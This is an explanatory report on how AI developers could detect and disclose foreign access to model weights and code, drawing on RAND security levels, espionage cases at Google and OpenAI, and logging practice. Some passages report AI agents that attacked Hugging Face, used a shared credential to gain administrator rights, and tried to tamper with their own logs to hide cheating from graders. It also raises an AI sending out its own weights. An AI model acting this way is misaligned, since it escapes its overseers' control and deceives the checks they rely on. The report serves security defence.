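# Detecting and disclosing foreign access to AI model weights and source code

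## What counts as foreign access to weights or source code?

Foreign access to an AI model occurs when someone with ties to another country reads, copies or uses the model or the software behind it. It ranges from a break-in by an intelligence service to routine work by an engineer on a visa. On 29 April 2026, US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about espionage by the People's Republic of China (PRC). In the letter, which appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), they asked what each company would tell the government if it detected or suspected such access. A company can report only what it can find out, so disclosure depends first on whether the developer knows if a foreign actor has had its weights or code.

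### Weights, source code and what leads to them

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, found that a thief who has them needs only computing hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of the network into which the numbers fit) to run a stolen copy. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These prices are old, but the gap between them explains why weights are attractive to steal. Whoever holds the weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Grassley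 and Banks made the same point when they compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint.

Source code here means the human-readable programs a developer uses to train, run and test its models. Stolen code reveals the developer's methods, but the thief still needs data, chips and a training run to produce a working model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that average pace, gaining two years of methods it lacked would let a rival reach the same performance with one-eighth of the computing. The thief can also use stolen methods in every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft.

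The distinction between the two is not sharp. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, and an architecture is compact enough to leave the building, in RAND's phrase, "in the mind of an engineer".

Grassley and Banks also asked about "weight-adjacent assets", which they did not define. The term reasonably covers whatever leads to the weights or helps someone rebuild them, such as login credentials, training methods and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save partway through training. These assets differ greatly in value. A stolen password yields nothing until somebody uses it, and the developer may cancel it first. A late checkpoint is already a model, perhaps only slightly weaker than the finished one. A company could truthfully say that nobody copied the final weights even if someone had taken the last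 checkpoint, so that answer alone would not show whether a comparable model had been stolen.

### Five kinds of access

Intrusion from outside can expose both weights and code. RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker might steal weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world. However, an intruder may break into a company and spend months in its email system without reaching the weights or the code.

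An insider already has some of the access that an intruder must gain. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and the report lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job as ways an attacker can obtain one. An engineer may be allowed to use a file at work but not to send it to a private account, so the sign to look for is the copying of the file.

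Viewing by an employee who is entitled to look is harder to classify. The engineer who reads source code as part of the job copies nothing and breaks no rule, yet goes home knowing how it works. For code this matters, since valuable methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. For weights it hardly does, because nobody memorises terabytes of numbers. (US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even when the employer approves of it.)

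A developer can also publish its weights or source code by accident, through a misconfigured server or a forgotten copy with weaker protection. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Once files are on public sites, any government can download them, whoever leaked them, and the developer can't tell from its own logs which governments have.

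The remaining kind of access, by far the most common, is use of the model through its ordinary interface. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights and code stay on the developer's servers. Customers who collect enough answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation, which needs no access to the weights. RAND still lists distillation as a route of attack because its report covers mimicry of weights as well as theft. The report also lists model extraction, which reconstructs a model from its outputs and is the only way to obtain weights through the ordinary interface. RAND estimated that an attacker limited to 100 tokens per second would probably need months to extract all the weights.

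Grassley and Banks also raised the case of an AI model or agent that itself tries to send weights out. This resembles copying by an insider, because the system would use whatever permissions the developer had given it. But there may be no foreign person involved.

### Who is foreign?

"Foreign" has at least four meanings in this debate. In the plainest sense, it refers to a state service, such as China's Ministry of State Security. It can also refer to a company tied to a foreign state through ownership or funding, though the company may not be acting on that state's instructions in a given case. It can refer to a person of any nationality whom such a service or company has recruited. Finally, it can refer to a foreign national, who may have no link to a government beyond citizenship.

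Grassley and Banks partly separated employees' nationality from access by foreign actors. They asked how many PRC nationals each company employs and how many of them can access the weights, and asked separately about access by "a PRC or foreign-linked actor". They counted nationals because, they said, Chinese programmes pay researchers abroad to send knowledge home, and people with family or money in China are easier to pressure. This is a serious argument about risk, but an employee's nationality is not evidence that a government has obtained the code.

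Nationality alone has served as the test for foreign access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including the company's own employees in the United States, according to a senators' letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models. According to the senators, the order was a response to a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which involves using a model rather than stealing its weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and argues for vetting foreign employees by risk rather than excluding them.

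Merging the four meanings produces errors in both directions. Suppose a developer employs two hundred foreign engineers who work on its code. If nationality is the test, foreign access happens every working day, and the company's "yes" to Congress is uninformative. If the question is about intelligence services, the same company may have to answer that it does not know. The nationality test also misses spies who are citizens. RAND's examples of human intelligence include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow. Both were American citizens with US government jobs, so a search confined to foreign staff would have missed them.

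### What a developer would have to establish

To say that a foreign government took its weights, a developer has to establish that someone accessed them, what that person copied, who the person was, and who they were acting for. The developer can have excellent evidence for one of these and none for another.

Evidence of access usually comes from a log, which records which account opened which file and when. A log covers only its own storage, so if researchers have copied the weights to another server, a clean log on the main server does not rule out access to the copy.

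The amount of data leaving the network can be a misleading guide to what the person copied. A thief does not need the weights at full precision. RAND advises developers to assume that a copy with four bits per weight would still perform decently, and that copy would be a quarter the size of a model stored at sixteen bits. RAND adds that in some architectures even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink a one-terabyte model to about 60 gigabytes. RAND recommends a safety margin of at least a factor of ten for reasons like these. Source code takes up so little space that the volume of outgoing data is almost no help in determining whether someone copied it.

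Investigators have to identify the person who used an account, not just the account itself. Outside attackers can pose as employees, so the account's owner may be a victim. Device records, door logs and traces of malicious software help investigators tell whether the employee or an outside attacker was responsible.

Whom the person acted for is the hardest of the four for a company to establish, because banks, police and intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence, such as payments, messages and job offers. Motive does not settle it either. Grassley and Banks mention a former Google employee, a Chinese national, whom a jury convicted of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI work. They write that the Justice Department found he was motivated by Chinese national policies to encourage the AI industry. Someone with that motive may have been following a government's instructions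 or only hoping to profit from its policies.

Proving that no access happened is a different task from proving that it did. "No evidence of access" means that nobody has found a trace. "Evidence of no access" means that the developer knew where every copy was, kept records on each that an intruder could not alter, and had someone examine those records for signs that a theft would have left. The first statement is easy to make but proves little. RAND warned that most advanced intruders, such as state hackers, persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer could conceivably make the second statement about weights, but it is hard to see what records would support it for code and methods, which are partly in people's heads.

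### RAND's five security levels

How much a developer can establish about an incident afterwards depends on what it recorded beforehand. The usual measure of a developer's security is the five-level scale (SL1 to SL5) in RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and set a level of protection against each class. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also does everything under SL1 and SL2.

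| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND adds in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Records of all sensitive interactions in a store that permits writing but no editing; controls on stray copies, or regular searches for them |
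| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Automatic detection of unusual traffic; manual checks on samples; a watch for queries that look like distillation; frequent searches for signs of compromise |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Logs that nobody can edit, because the hardware prevents it; an alert for any communication outside known patterns |
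| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new monitoring item |

RAND adds no new monitoring item at SL5, relying instead on isolation. Weights outside production use sit on a network with no outside connection, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave it in a month, and nobody works on the system alone. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The security level needed also depends on which meaning of "foreign" applies. A foreign company that steals trade secrets belongs with the industrial spies covered by SL3, while defending against a state intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5.

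The levels are also estimates by experts, who agreed less at higher levels. Their opinions converged on SL1 and SL2, but on the top two levels they ranged from the view that SL3 measures would hold off everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even a well-earned rating describes only how hard a theft would be, so it doesn't establish that no theft took place.

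Others have since built on the scale, and RAND has revised part of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out the top level as a list of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It says the system should plausibly thwart top-priority operations, which is slightly stricter than RAND's original wording of "most" such operations. In August, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned SL3 into 262 controls from the same catalogue, which RAND thinks a developer can put in place within six to twelve months. If the Financial Times reporting relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* is right, OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3, which makes it the level that matters most in practice at present.

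None of these weight levels covers source code. RAND deliberately left code out of its 2024 report, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues filled part of the gap with a parallel scale for methods, the insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A developer has to meet a suitable weight level first and then add measures for the places where methods are kept, such as documents, chat channels and laptops. The two ratings can differ, as in their example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights but stays at level 2 on its methods. Such a company might be able to say very little about who had read its code, even if it could say a good deal about who had accessed its weights.

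## How was access discovered in the known cases?

Five known incidents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic show some of the ways developers discover that someone has taken or read their secrets. Prosecutors allege a foreign connection in two of them. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026, though a judge has since thrown out half the verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. The other three incidents were break-ins by outsiders, two of them by security companies that reported what they had done. Nobody has shown that model weights left the company in any of the five.

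### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read what he later took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the AI chips that Google designs, the machines it builds around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival with these files would know more about building the equipment that trains a model, but would not have a model. Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about Google's AI models, but the charges did not cover that information. In its account of the verdict, the Justice Department did not say whether he ever opened any weights.

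Google restricted the files to employees who needed them and logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It ran a data loss prevention system, software that monitors for sensitive material leaving the network. It also had an automatic alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", for accounts that logged in from one place while the owner's badge opened a door in another.

Ding got past the monitoring without any technical skill by copying text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Prosecutors wrote that this helped him "evade immediate detection" but did not explain why it worked. Presumably the software checked for known files or labels, and the new PDFs matched neither. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury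 he had copied diagrams the same way.

Google did notice a later, smaller upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not disclose the thousand or so files from the previous year, and the prosecutors' account does not suggest that Google reviewed his upload history at that point.

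On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented a Shanghai start-up called Zhisuan as its chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. This led the company to suspend his access, lock his laptop and search his network activity, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also saw in footage from the entrance to his building that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. If he logged in from there on those days, this was the kind of mismatch the location alert was designed to catch, but prosecutors did not mention any such alert.

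Just over nineteen months passed between the first upload and its discovery. Google's logs contained the evidence throughout, but nobody had a reason to look for it. If Congress had asked Google in June 2023 whether an employee with business in China had taken its AI secrets, the company could honestly have answered that it had no evidence of this, even though the files were already in Ding's private account.

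The three weeks between the interview and the search also mattered. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the affidavit. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

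It took longer to establish how much he had taken. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors alleged that he took "more than 500" files, although the FBI had obtained a warrant for the contents of his accounts two months earlier. Eleven months later the figure was more than 1,000. The government eventually counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. These figures are consistent because the earlier ones were minimums, but the first was less than half the eventual total.

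The trial concerned 105 of the documents, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories of trade secret. Ding's lawyers argued that they were not secrets because Google had already described much of the technology in published patents. The jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Grassley and Banks cited this verdict in their letter. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He wrote that the trial had produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that he meant to hand secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

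On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison on the trade-secret counts, which still stand, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing his conviction. The State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

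It remains unclear who besides Ding read the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that prosecutors told the jury he uploaded more of Google's documents when possible investors asked for technical detail. This suggests that he was using the material to raise money, but it doesn't establish that an investor, a colleague or an official ever received a copy.

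### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Much less is public about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI. A Reuters investigation from autumn 2026, carried by The Indian Express, reported that an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The article does not give dates for the intrusion, identify the hacker or explain how OpenAI noticed.

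Before the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the breach. Nothing reported about the breach links it to China.

OpenAI's statement describes where the hacker went, but an outsider would want to know more than that. If the hacker stayed in Slack, the weights were probably safe, because large models aren't stored in chat channels. But engineers discuss their methods there, and a message explaining why one design beat another could be more useful to a competitor than many pages of code. The hacker did obtain details about GPT-4.

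### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room that executives used. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). The FBI arrested Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, on 8 or 9 October (reports differ), and the company fired him. He is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States.

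Alfozan faces a single charge of using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. By late November, prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or espionage. He denies taking secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due in January.

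The device captured conversations rather than files. Prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, dozens of them from meetings or conversations at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). They said many include discussion of "what may be trade secrets". He appeared to have sorted the recordings by date, made AI transcripts of some and uploaded some to Dropbox. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 that draws on the Financial Times, says the recordings total over 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

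It is unclear how long the recording lasted. Investigators say Alfozan installed the device on 28 September, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Antena 3 reports that a routine check found it the same month, so it would have been in place for at most a couple of days. Yet the recordings on his computer run throughout September. If both accounts are right, he must have recorded the earlier meetings some other way, perhaps with another device. UA.News reports that his phone held photographs of a second recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, which prosecutors regard as possible preparation for more bugs. His lawyers say the electronics found in his home monitor heating, water use and a cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

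The scale of the alleged recording was discovered from Alfozan's own computer, which OpenAI had no power to seize, rather than from the search of the office.

OpenAI also had evidence from Codex, one of its own tools. According to court filings, Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex about the company's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He asked about a visit that ministry officials made to OpenAI on 9 September, and later about any internal discussion of it. None of the reports mentions an alert about these queries, which may have looked like an engineer's curiosity about his home country. They seem to have become significant only after the device was found, much as Ding's uploads did after his conference talk.

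When the court first refused bail in October, OpenAI said it had no indications of improper access to its weights, its code or its customers' data, according to UA.News. This "no evidence" statement came weeks before prosecutors described the audio files. It could still be entirely accurate, because the alleged recordings are of meetings, which the statement didn't mention. But it doesn't show that nothing valuable left the company.

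It is also unknown whether anyone else has heard the recordings. Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project. In the filings as reported, prosecutors do not allege that he sent any of these people a recording.

### Who could read OpenAI's code?

OpenAI's statement also refers to "improper" access, so it matters how much access was proper. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that most of its code sat in a single shared repository (a monorepo). Anyone who could open it could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. An engineer who read about another team's project there would have broken no access rule, so a search for improper access would not find that reading.

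The Indian Express reported that OpenAI employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The sources are anonymous and have a grievance, but they describe a specific arrangement that OpenAI has only partly disputed. The company says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. It also says that the monorepo contains only some of its code and excludes critical details of its models, such as the weights.

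Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, tested this arrangement in July 2026. It said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the monorepo. The researchers shared their findings with OpenAI, which thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The Indian Express did not report how long the researchers had access or whether OpenAI had noticed them before they shared their findings.

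I would treat this as the most worrying of the five cases for source code, because the intruders were outsiders and reached a large amount of it. They also used employees' accounts, so some of their activity may have looked like normal staff work. The monorepo's size used to give it some protection, because a thief had to find the valuable parts in dense, complicated code, but AI agents can now do that searching. OpenAI has been trying to catch up, and one of Reuters's sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

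### Cathedral at Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, an American start-up that does cyber work for the US military and government, carried out the break-in at Anthropic. It was a useful test of whether a developer would notice an intruder, even though no foreign actor was involved. Cathedral reported its results through Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and its AI agents then got in within twelve hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

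Cathedral and Anthropic describe the result differently. Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. The Indian Express adds that employees discussed sensitive details of models in some of the Slack channels. Anthropic told reporters that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, and that the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records. Both accounts can be true, because "limited" describes the number of systems, and a single chat channel can contain a lot of information. TechRadar, citing Gizmodo, reported that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

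Anthropic's monitoring did better here than Google's did with Ding, where the delay was nineteen months. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that the company had shut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Still, the agents needed less than half a day to get in, so they may have copied what they wanted before the company responded. The monitoring also flagged only some of the activity, so if Cathedral withheld part of what it did, as Anthropic alleges, Anthropic had to reconstruct the rest from its own records.

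TechRadar reported that Cathedral did not access source code or model weights. This is a firmer claim than "no indications". It is plausible because the systems Anthropic named run the business rather than train models, but outsiders have only the company's word for it.

Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws. I find this less reassuring, since the company caught part of what Cathedral did and learned of more because Cathedral wanted credit for it. A foreign intelligence service that used the same route would not have reported it. An unnamed Trump administration official drew a similar conclusion, telling the Washington Post that the Chinese potentially weren't far behind. But that is a guess about capability. Cathedral showed that the route was open, but not that anyone else had used it.

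### Comparing the cases

| Case | What someone reached | Time before discovery | What revealed it | Developer on weights and code | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Over 1,000 files on chips, data centres and their software | Just over 19 months | A conference talk, followed by a search of old logs | No separate statement in the court record; charges did not concern weights | Who else read the files |
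| Outsider, OpenAI, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | Not reported | Not reported | Hacker reached only company-wide Slack channels | Who the hacker was |
| Hacktron, OpenAI, 2026 | Internal systems, including the shared code repository | Not reported | The researchers shared their findings | The repository does not hold weights or all the code | Whether monitoring noticed |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (accused, denies the charge) | Allegedly, dozens of meetings | About three weeks, going by the recordings | A routine check of a room | No indications of improper access | Whether anyone else heard the recordings |
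| Cathedral, Anthropic | Sales, HR and IT systems; Slack messages | Hours to days | Monitoring, in part, and Cathedral's own report | Neither accessed | How much the monitoring missed |

In three of the four cases where the cause of discovery is known, the developer learned the most important facts from a source other than its own monitoring. The exception may be Anthropic, which detected part of the intrusion on its own. Google's monitoring also detected one upload, in December 2023, but the company accepted Ding's explanation.

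Five cases are far too few to say how often any of this happens, and they are not a fair sample because they include only cases that someone discovered and made public. Hacktron and Cathedral look for weaknesses as a business and benefit from publicity when they succeed. Ding introduced himself to an audience as the head of a Chinese start-up. A competent spy would have avoided such attention, so cases involving one are less likely to appear in this sample.

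Such a sample can be badly misleading. Suppose that ten careless insiders and ten skilled state hackers each steal something from AI developers, and that half the insiders get caught but only one in twenty of the hackers. On average, the public would hear about ten times as many insiders as hackers and would conclude that insiders were nearly the whole problem, even though the two groups were the same size. The real detection rates are unknown, but a gap of this kind is likely, given that RAND's interviewees said state attacks rarely become public.

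The same bias affects the times in the table. A theft that takes ten years to discover cannot yet appear in a list of thefts from 2022 onwards, so the true average delay is probably longer than the average for these cases. For the same reason, the fact that the list includes no stolen weights is weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

The known cases are few, but Ding's is enough to show that a well-resourced company can fail to notice an employee removing its AI secrets. He did it for almost a year at Google, one of the richest technology companies in the world. It is somewhat encouraging that Google could date his uploads long afterwards, but it could do so only because it had logged them and kept the logs.

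## What monitoring and logs would show that weights or code were copied?

A developer would need several kinds of records to trace a theft of weights the way Google traced Linwei Ding's uploads. A weight file passes through a series of systems between storage and the servers that handle customer requests, and each system's log covers only its own part of the route.

### The route of a weight file

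Suppose a developer keeps its finished weights as encrypted files in cloud storage. To deploy the model, an automated job logs in under its own account, requests the files from storage, and uses a separate key service to decrypt them. A program on each server loads the decrypted weights into the memory of the AI chips, and the servers begin answering customers. A thief has to break in somewhere along this route or find a copy left elsewhere.

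| Step | Record needed | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Account, device, place and time | An account in use on an unfamiliar device, or in two places at once | A thief at the owner's own computer |
| Reading the file | Account, file and number of bytes | A read by an account that has no part in running the model | Copies stored elsewhere |
| Using the decryption key | Account, key, time and requesting machine | An unexpected machine unlocking the weights | Any copying after the file is unlocked |
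| Running a program | Program, who started it and what it opened | A copying tool on a server that should only run the model | Machines without monitoring software |
| Network transfer | Source, destination and volume | A large flow to an unfamiliar address | Small transfers, or traffic through an approved service |
| Removable media | Serial number of the drive and files written to it | A portable drive attached to a sensitive machine | Physical theft of the server's own disks |

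These records are most useful when compared with each other. In a normal deployment, a known account reads the model file, the key service decrypts it for a known machine, and the traffic stays inside the developer's network. A key request without a matching file read could mean someone is decrypting a copy kept elsewhere, while a file read without a key request could mean someone has taken the encrypted file and still needs the key.

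The key service's log may not show every time a file is decrypted. Cloud systems commonly encrypt each file with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key that never leaves the key service. The service logs the request to decrypt the file's key, but whoever receives that key can use it to decrypt any number of copies of the file without making another request.

Login records show which account was used, which is little help if many users share it. OpenAI's technical report on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes such a case. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads used one shared credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, so a login did not by itself show which agent had used the credential. OpenAI removed it from new workloads only after agents had used it to gain administrator rights.

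Intruders can also bypass the file log by copying a whole server. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a spying campaign against American companies, including law firms and technology companies, that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder return unnoticed. Investigators from Google and its security business Mandiant attribute the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. In at least two cases, the intruders took control of the software that manages a company's virtual servers and used it to copy whole servers. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. A log of file reads on the original server would probably have contained nothing unusual, but the management software recorded the copying. In a log extract reproduced in the paper, an administrator account copies a server and deletes the copy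 28 minutes later.

Forgotten copies are even harder to monitor, because nobody thinks to check their logs. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work on the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack and locked down their weights. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI had missed this checkpoint for days even though it was searching for its own files during an emergency.

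For source code, the main record is the repository's log of who downloaded which project. According to Yoder and colleagues, the BRICKSTORM intruders logged in to companies' internal code stores with legitimate credentials and downloaded whole repositories through the ordinary web interface. In a log, this looks much like an engineer at work. Context such as a device the engineer has never used or a project far from their own might reveal the copying, so the developer has to match the code log against the login records.

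### Logs that an intruder cannot alter

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can usually edit or delete its logs. Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM intruders created an account to install their software and deleted the account shortly afterwards. In several cases they also removed the software, and investigators found it only in old backups.

The usual defence is to send each log entry, within seconds, to a separate system with different administrators. That system accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted before a set date. An intruder who takes over the weight server can stop it from sending more entries but cannot alter or delete those already sent. RAND asks for such a store at SL2 and above.

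A developer can also chain log entries together so that tampering becomes visible. Each new entry includes a hash, a short value calculated from the entire previous entry, including that entry's own hash. If someone alters entry 500, it no longer matches the hash in entry 501. An intruder could hide the change only by recalculating every later hash, so the developer regularly leaves a copy of the latest hash with someone outside the system. If the intruder then rewrites earlier entries, the log will no longer match that copy.

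Neither method can recover events that a machine never recorded. According to Yoder and colleagues, companies often leave network appliances such as firewalls and remote-access gateways out of their inventories and central logs. The BRICKSTORM intruders preferred to install their software on such machines. A developer can at least detect when a machine it does monitor stops reporting. For example, if every server has to report once a minute, an hour without reports needs an explanation.

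Another reason for developers to keep logs out of reach is that AI agents may try to alter them. OpenAI found that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

### How long to keep the logs

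Logs also have to go back far enough to cover the theft. Yoder and colleagues report that the BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases the intrusion had lasted longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators struggled to establish how the intruders had got in. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's annual report on its investigations, warns that the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days leaves companies unable to see what happened in such cases.

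A company that discovers an intruder on day 393 and has 90 days of logs has no record of the first 303 days, or 77% of the intrusion. With a year of logs, it would be missing only the first 28 days, or 7%, but those days would include the break-in. Since 393 days is an average, some of the intrusions presumably lasted longer.

The same problem could easily have hidden Ding's theft. If Google had kept its upload logs for only 90 days, its search at the end of December 2023 would have found the small upload from that month but none of the thousand or so files he had taken earlier.

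Most intrusions are much shorter than the BRICKSTORM ones. Kutscher reports a median dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, of 14 days across Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring.

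An AI developer worried about foreign governments should plan around the espionage figure, because spies, unlike criminals seeking a ransom, don't have to reveal themselves. Ninety days of logs would miss the first month of even a 122-day intrusion. Like the known cases at AI developers, the figure leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

Kutscher also reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, the first sign came from outside, for instance from the police, a customer or the attacker. The sample covers companies in general, and AI developers may do better, but the figures suggest that the cases at Google and OpenAI are not unusual.

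The most useful logs are small enough to keep cheaply for years. A record of a login, file read or key request might take up a kilobyte, so a million of them a day would fill about 365 gigabytes a year, which is less than one copy of a large model takes up. Logs of customers' conversations are bigger and more sensitive, and a developer may have promised to delete them. It would be sensible to keep the access records for several years and the conversations for a shorter time.

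### Egress limits

Logs help stop a theft only if someone reads them before the thief has finished. Egress limits can give developers more time to do this by capping how much data may leave a protected network in a given period.

The time needed to transfer a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table below repeats this calculation for slower connections and smaller files, assuming the thief has the whole connection. The middle row uses the smallest copy size implied by RAND's estimates.

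| What leaves | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Reduced copy (60 gigabytes) | 8 minutes | 13 hours | 5.6 days |
| Code base (20 megabytes) | 0.16 seconds | 16 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

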